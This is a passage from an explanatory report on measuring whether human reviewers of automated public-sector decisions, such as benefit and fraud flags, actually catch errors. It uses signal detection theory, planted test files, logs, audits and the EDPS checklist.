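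*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, by detecting its errors, or, in the most demanding case, by getting better results with the system than either would alone. Office A detects errors well, but whether it meets the most demanding standard depends on how many mistakes its officials would make without the system's recommendations. If they would make only 150, the agency should switch the system off. The table also doesn't measure severity, since it counts a refusal that leaves a family without rent money the same as a small overpayment.

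### Skill and willingness to override

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose assessing reviewers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Here, officials have to detect wrong recommendations, so their *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations they override. This is 70% in Office A (350 of 500) and 4% in Office B. Their *false-alarm rate* is the share of right recommendations they override, which is about 0.5% in Office A (50 of 9,500) and again 4% in Office B.

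The theory assumes that an official forms an impression of how doubtful each recommendation looks and overrides it if the doubt passes a certain cut-off. Wrong recommendations look more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For Office A, *z* is 0.52 for the hit rate and −2.56 for the false-alarm rate, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.1. For Office B, the two rates are equal, so the sensitivity is zero.

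The cut-off determines the officials' *response bias*, their readiness to report an error. Suppose Office A's managers tell staff to override whenever they are in doubt, and the hit rate rises to 90%. If the staff are no better at distinguishing correct recommendations from mistaken ones, their false-alarm rate must rise to about 3.6%. They then correct 450 mistakes but wrongly override about 340 correct recommendations, and wrong decisions nearly double to about 390. The managers may still be right to want this, because it prevents 100 more of the system's mistakes. It also adds about 290 new ones, so it is worthwhile if the system's mistakes are at least three times as harmful as those the staff introduce.

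Evaluators should state what they want the official to detect. Benk (2026) applies the theory to analysts who confirm suspects and notes that a lower threshold increases the risk of false accusations even if accuracy stays high. An official who confirms nearly every fraud flag has a low threshold for accusing people but a high threshold for doubting the software.

Calculating the figures separately for different groups also helps. *Signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, a study of US child-welfare services, found roughly the same sensitivity for white, Black and Hispanic children but pronounced differences in the decision threshold, which an average for the whole service would have hidden. The study treats substantiated allegations as true, so any bias in the service's findings could affect the result.

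Langer and his co-authors point out that an evaluator must choose a standard of fairness before testing whether reviewers notice unfair recommendations. Amsterdam's welfare model looked biased against different groups under different measures, so the same override could count as a hit under one measure and a false alarm under another.

The formula for *d*′ assumes that a reviewer's doubts about right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width. It also gives an infinite result if a reviewer catches every mistake in a small test. An agency should therefore also publish the four counts used to calculate *d*′.

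### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Even Office A's staff can correct only what the software sends them. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much what they receive can depend on a system's settings. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. These differed, for instance, in whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason before answering. Measured against human coders' labels, the set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2 to 70.3%.

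Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that would send any answer with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. Depending on the set-up, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers.

| | Default set-up | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of answers not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |

These percentages imply that a perfect reviewer could correct about 240 of the 365 wrong labels under the default set-up, but only about six of 378 when the model is prompted to give an explanation first. An agency that switched to the second set-up could therefore lose nearly all of its human review without changing the threshold or the staff.

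The low figure may come from how Yorke's procedure read the score. When the model reasoned first, the procedure may have taken the score from a word before the final answer and so not measured confidence in that answer. The experiment does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, and it did not test any reviewers. But an agency could easily make the same mistake. An auditor should ask what share of the system's errors reaches a reviewer, and ask again after each update. If 65% of errors reach a reviewer, who catches 70% of them, the agency corrects only about 46% of all errors.

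### Planted mistakes and blind second opinions

Airports can test their X-ray screeners with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes. It inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they noticed them. A benefits agency could test its officials in the same way by planting fictional claims. An evaluator might write a file in which the payslips show a low income, attach a recommendation to refuse the claim because the income is too high, and mix the file in with an official's ordinary work.

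An evaluator can measure the hit rate directly by planting mistakes, because she knows the right answers. She also needs to plant files with correct recommendations, since otherwise an official who overrode every recommendation would get a perfect score. She needs enough files to estimate the rate precisely. If officials catch 14 of 20 planted mistakes, their true hit rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78%. Twenty files would be enough to distinguish Office A from Office B, but too few to distinguish a good office from a mediocre one.

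The main weakness of planting mistakes is that evaluators can plant only the kinds they think of. The test files may also be tidier than real ones, and officials who expect many tests may read more carefully than usual. Planted mistakes should therefore be about as rare as real ones. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind, with records of officials' speed and accuracy, provided that the tests do not affect members of the public or make the officials' work worse.

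In a blind second review, a second official decides a real case without seeing the first decision or, ideally, the software's recommendation. The EDPS contrasts such parallel reviews with sequential ones, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision. A sequential review leaves time for reflection, but the first judgement may influence the second.

When two officials disagree, an evaluator knows which cases to examine but not which official is right. Agreement can be even less informative. Two officials who each refuse 5% of claims at random will agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Officials may also agree because they share a prejudice or misread the rules in the same way. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently.

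An evaluator should keep the cases that officials disagree about and have a third person settle them, preferably with more evidence, such as a call to the claimant. Discarding these cases could make an office look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

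### Random assignment and computer logs

A randomised trial like the one in Wisconsin's bail hearings shows how a recommendation changes officials' decisions. To find out how officials change the system's results, an evaluator has to compare their decisions with what the software would have done alone. The agency can do this with little extra work if it stores every recommendation, although some outcomes will remain unknown.

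Agencies can also randomly assign officials to different review procedures. For example, some might see the recommendation immediately and others only after recording their own view. These tests are useful because a remedy that works in one setting may fail in another. In a medical experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, requiring physicians to assess the patient independently did not improve their oversight.

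Officials who have worked with a system for years may still make the decisions it would recommend, even when a test hides its recommendations from them. They also talk to colleagues who still see the recommendations. An agency can reduce this second problem by assigning whole offices, instead of individuals, to each review method, but then it needs many offices to tell the effect of the method from ordinary differences between offices.

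Timing records can show that a proper review was impossible. If an official approves a refusal ten seconds after opening a 40-page file, she has not read it. The EDPS checklist tells agencies to measure the average reaction time, but averages can mislead. If an official signs 120 recommendations after ten seconds each and spends 14 minutes on each of 30 others, her average is almost three minutes. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and a record of which documents the official opened before deciding.

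Logs do not show whether an official was thinking about a case. A file may stay open during a phone call, and officials who know that managers monitor their time can leave it open on purpose. Even accurate records can be lost. Yorke lost the raw outputs of her main experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them, and the Dutch finance ministry could not recover old scores from its childcare model. An auditor should check early that the agency can reconstruct a decision from two years ago.

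### Finished decisions and appeals

In an outcome audit, investigators take a sample of finished decisions and establish the right answer for each as thoroughly as they can. The EDPS suggests a fixed rate, for example 10% of the logs, and wants the sample to include both positive and negative decisions. For the two offices, that would mean 1,000 files each, but only about 40 of them would be overrides.

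A smaller sample can reveal more if investigators draw overrides and accepted recommendations separately. Suppose they check 200 of each office's 400 overrides and 600 of its 9,600 accepted recommendations:

| Expected mistakes found | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Among 200 overrides | 25 | 190 |
| Among 600 accepted recommendations | 9 | 30 |

The investigators can then scale these results up to the full caseload to estimate the hit rate and false-alarm rate. They must include accepted recommendations, because every wrong recommendation that officials missed is among them. They should also check cases that the software never flagged.

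People outside the sample may never learn about a mistake in their case. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and checking that the sample represents different groups. The investigators may also share the officials' assumptions, so an outside auditor should examine some files independently.

Appeal statistics are easier to collect, but they cover only the people who appeal. A high success rate may mean that the office makes many mistakes, or that only people with strong cases appeal. A sudden change is more informative, for example if successful appeals double in one office or nearly all concern the same rule. Investigators can then check a random sample of similar decisions that nobody appealed.

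A real audit may use none of these methods. Eticas reported how often Spanish police kept VioGén's automatic result, and the EDPS presents this figure as a measure of dependence on automation. But like the override rates of the two offices, it does not show whether the results officers changed were the ones that needed changing. The evaluation of live facial recognition in London went further, because it compared officers' judgements with how often the matches were correct. A similar comparison was possible in Allegheny County only because of a software fault.

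### Evidence that an auditor can request

These tests can show that reviewers fail, but often not why. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that an effective reviewer must meet. She needs enough power to change the outcome, and she must understand the situation well enough to know when and how to act. She also needs enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which she may lack if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

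| Condition | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Written authority to override; a demonstration that an override changes the decision; records of who has stopped the system and what happened to them |
| Understanding | The screen and documents that officials see; training that includes known failures; results on planted mistakes |
| Self-control | Maximum caseload per shift; time spent on each case; other duties during reviews; breaks and rotation |
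| Fitting intentions | Performance targets; conflicting duties; officials' confidential accounts of what happens when they disagree |

Demonstrations matter because a reviewer with the formal power to intervene may be unable to do so in practice. Sterz and her co-authors give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. The job itself can also create bad intentions. In their hiring example, a manager must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can make the selection fairer only by inviting people who look less suitable.

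According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who has power, understanding and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If an auditor finds that an official lacked one of these, that is a reason not to blame the official for a mistake, and it is also a problem for the agency to fix. However, each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough in a given job.

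The EDPS checklist covers much of the same ground in more practical detail. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, and it states that it is not a formal compliance test. Among other things, it asks whether:

- officials can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal,
- the agency periodically tests how well they decide without the software,
- more than one person independently checks decisions with serious effects,
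- managers receive regular figures on error detection and overrides,
- the agency reconsiders its oversight whenever it updates the system.

The item on deciding without the software is especially useful because it can show whether staff are losing the skill they need to notice a bad recommendation. It also supplies the figure missing for Office A, which is how many mistakes its officials would make alone.

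Other items need some care. The checklist calls for systems to display confidence scores, but Yorke's experiment shows why an agency should first check what a score measures. The checklist also lists override frequency as a performance indicator, which would not reveal anything wrong in Office B. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use. This is sensible, but the checklist does not define "frequent".

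According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), an organisation's data protection impact assessment should record how far people are involved and at what stage. An auditor can compare the assessment with the logs. If it describes individual review but most approvals take ten seconds, she has found a problem before testing anyone.

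### Pre-set patterns and systems without a reviewer

When officials write the search criteria themselves, an evaluator should measure each criterion separately. At the 2019 rate, European passenger screening flagged 590 people per 100,000, and reviewers forwarded 110 of them, or 19%. Suppose one criterion produced 300 of those flags and reviewers forwarded only two. Reviewers would then have forwarded 37% of the other 290. Nobody could tell from the total that dropping one criterion would cut the number of people flagged by about half.

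Evaluators should also check that the unit learns the outcomes of its flags. They can run fictional bookings through the software to check that it applies each rule as written, including its exceptions. They can also ask who last reviewed each rule, on what evidence, and which rules the unit has changed or dropped. If the unit has dropped no rules in three years, its officials may have chosen them unusually well, but it is more likely that nobody is checking them.

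A fully automated system has no human reviewer, so an evaluator can't measure a reviewer's hit rate. The relevant human control is what Gaube and colleagues call *systemic oversight*, in which people watch results across many cases and change the system to prevent future harm. A useful measure is how many people a fault affects before someone stops it. If an agency issues 100,000 decisions a month and a fault corrupts 0.5% of them, the fault harms 500 people a month. If staff take four months to notice it and another two weeks to stop the system, the fault harms 2,250 people.

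An agency can test human control by rehearsing a failure. Evaluators introduce a fault into a test copy of the system, for example by treating every applicant's savings as income, and record how long the monitoring staff take to notice. They then ask the staff to halt the copy, preferably at a weekend, to find out who has the authority to do so and whether that person can be reached. Finally, they ask for a list of everyone affected by the fault. Without such a list, the agency can correct decisions only for people who complain.

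Evaluators should also send test notices to ordinary people and ask them what the agency decided, why, and how to object. If half the readers cannot answer, evaluators can learn little about the quality of the decisions from the number of appeals.

### Should the agency have to prove it first?

Under Green's proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification, and the agency may adopt the system only if the justification is approved. The burden of proof falls on the agency, so critics no longer have to show afterwards that the human oversight failed.

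In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They urge readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) observed that no general assessment of human overseers' reliability was available. He proposes treating them as fallible from the start. According to the EDPS's summary, he would have agencies publish the results of tests on their overseers, rotate people in supervisory roles and allow courts to review how the oversight works.

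Current rules do not go this far. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents and found that both sets call for testing and oversight, but leave agencies and developers important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. One British framework gives the example of a test in which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That would be a poor test of Office B, because its reviewers cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones.

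Outside review could have helped in 2020, when the British regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise exam grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An external advisory group had no power to change anything. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about its welfare model, but they could not stop it either. Green's approval requirement is meant to prevent review without the power to change or stop a system.

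Empirical tests of human oversight cost far more than checklists, but checklists may certify oversight that does not work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that empirical tests need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result.

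However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Office B might pass because it has trained its staff, limited their caseload and installed a good override button, even if human control doesn't work there. The possible harm is therefore a better reason to run a test than an unclear checklist result. Some tests also take a manageable amount of time. If each of 100 planted files takes two hours to write and ten minutes to review, the test takes about 217 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. That is reasonable for an office with 10,000 cases a year, but not for one with 300, which might have to rely on tests from similar offices.

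Delay is a more serious objection, because the existing process also makes mistakes. Suppose officials working alone make 700 wrong decisions a year, and a new system with human review is equally likely to turn out like Office A or Office B. If the system is good, delaying it for a six-month test would cause 250 extra wrong decisions. If it is bad, the test would prevent 160 wrong decisions for every year the system would otherwise have stayed in use. On average, the test prevents more mistakes than it causes only if a bad system would otherwise stay in use for more than about 19 months. Michigan's automated fraud findings continued for 22 months, and Robodebt's averaging continued for over four years.

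An agency can also shorten the delay. It can run the software in the background while officials decide as before, which tests the recommendations without affecting anyone. It can then introduce the system in a few randomly chosen offices, plant mistakes there and compare the results with those of the other offices. The public would still have to approve wider use, but it could then base its decision on the agency's own figures. Fraud investigators who want to keep their criteria secret can still publish how many planted mistakes their officials caught.
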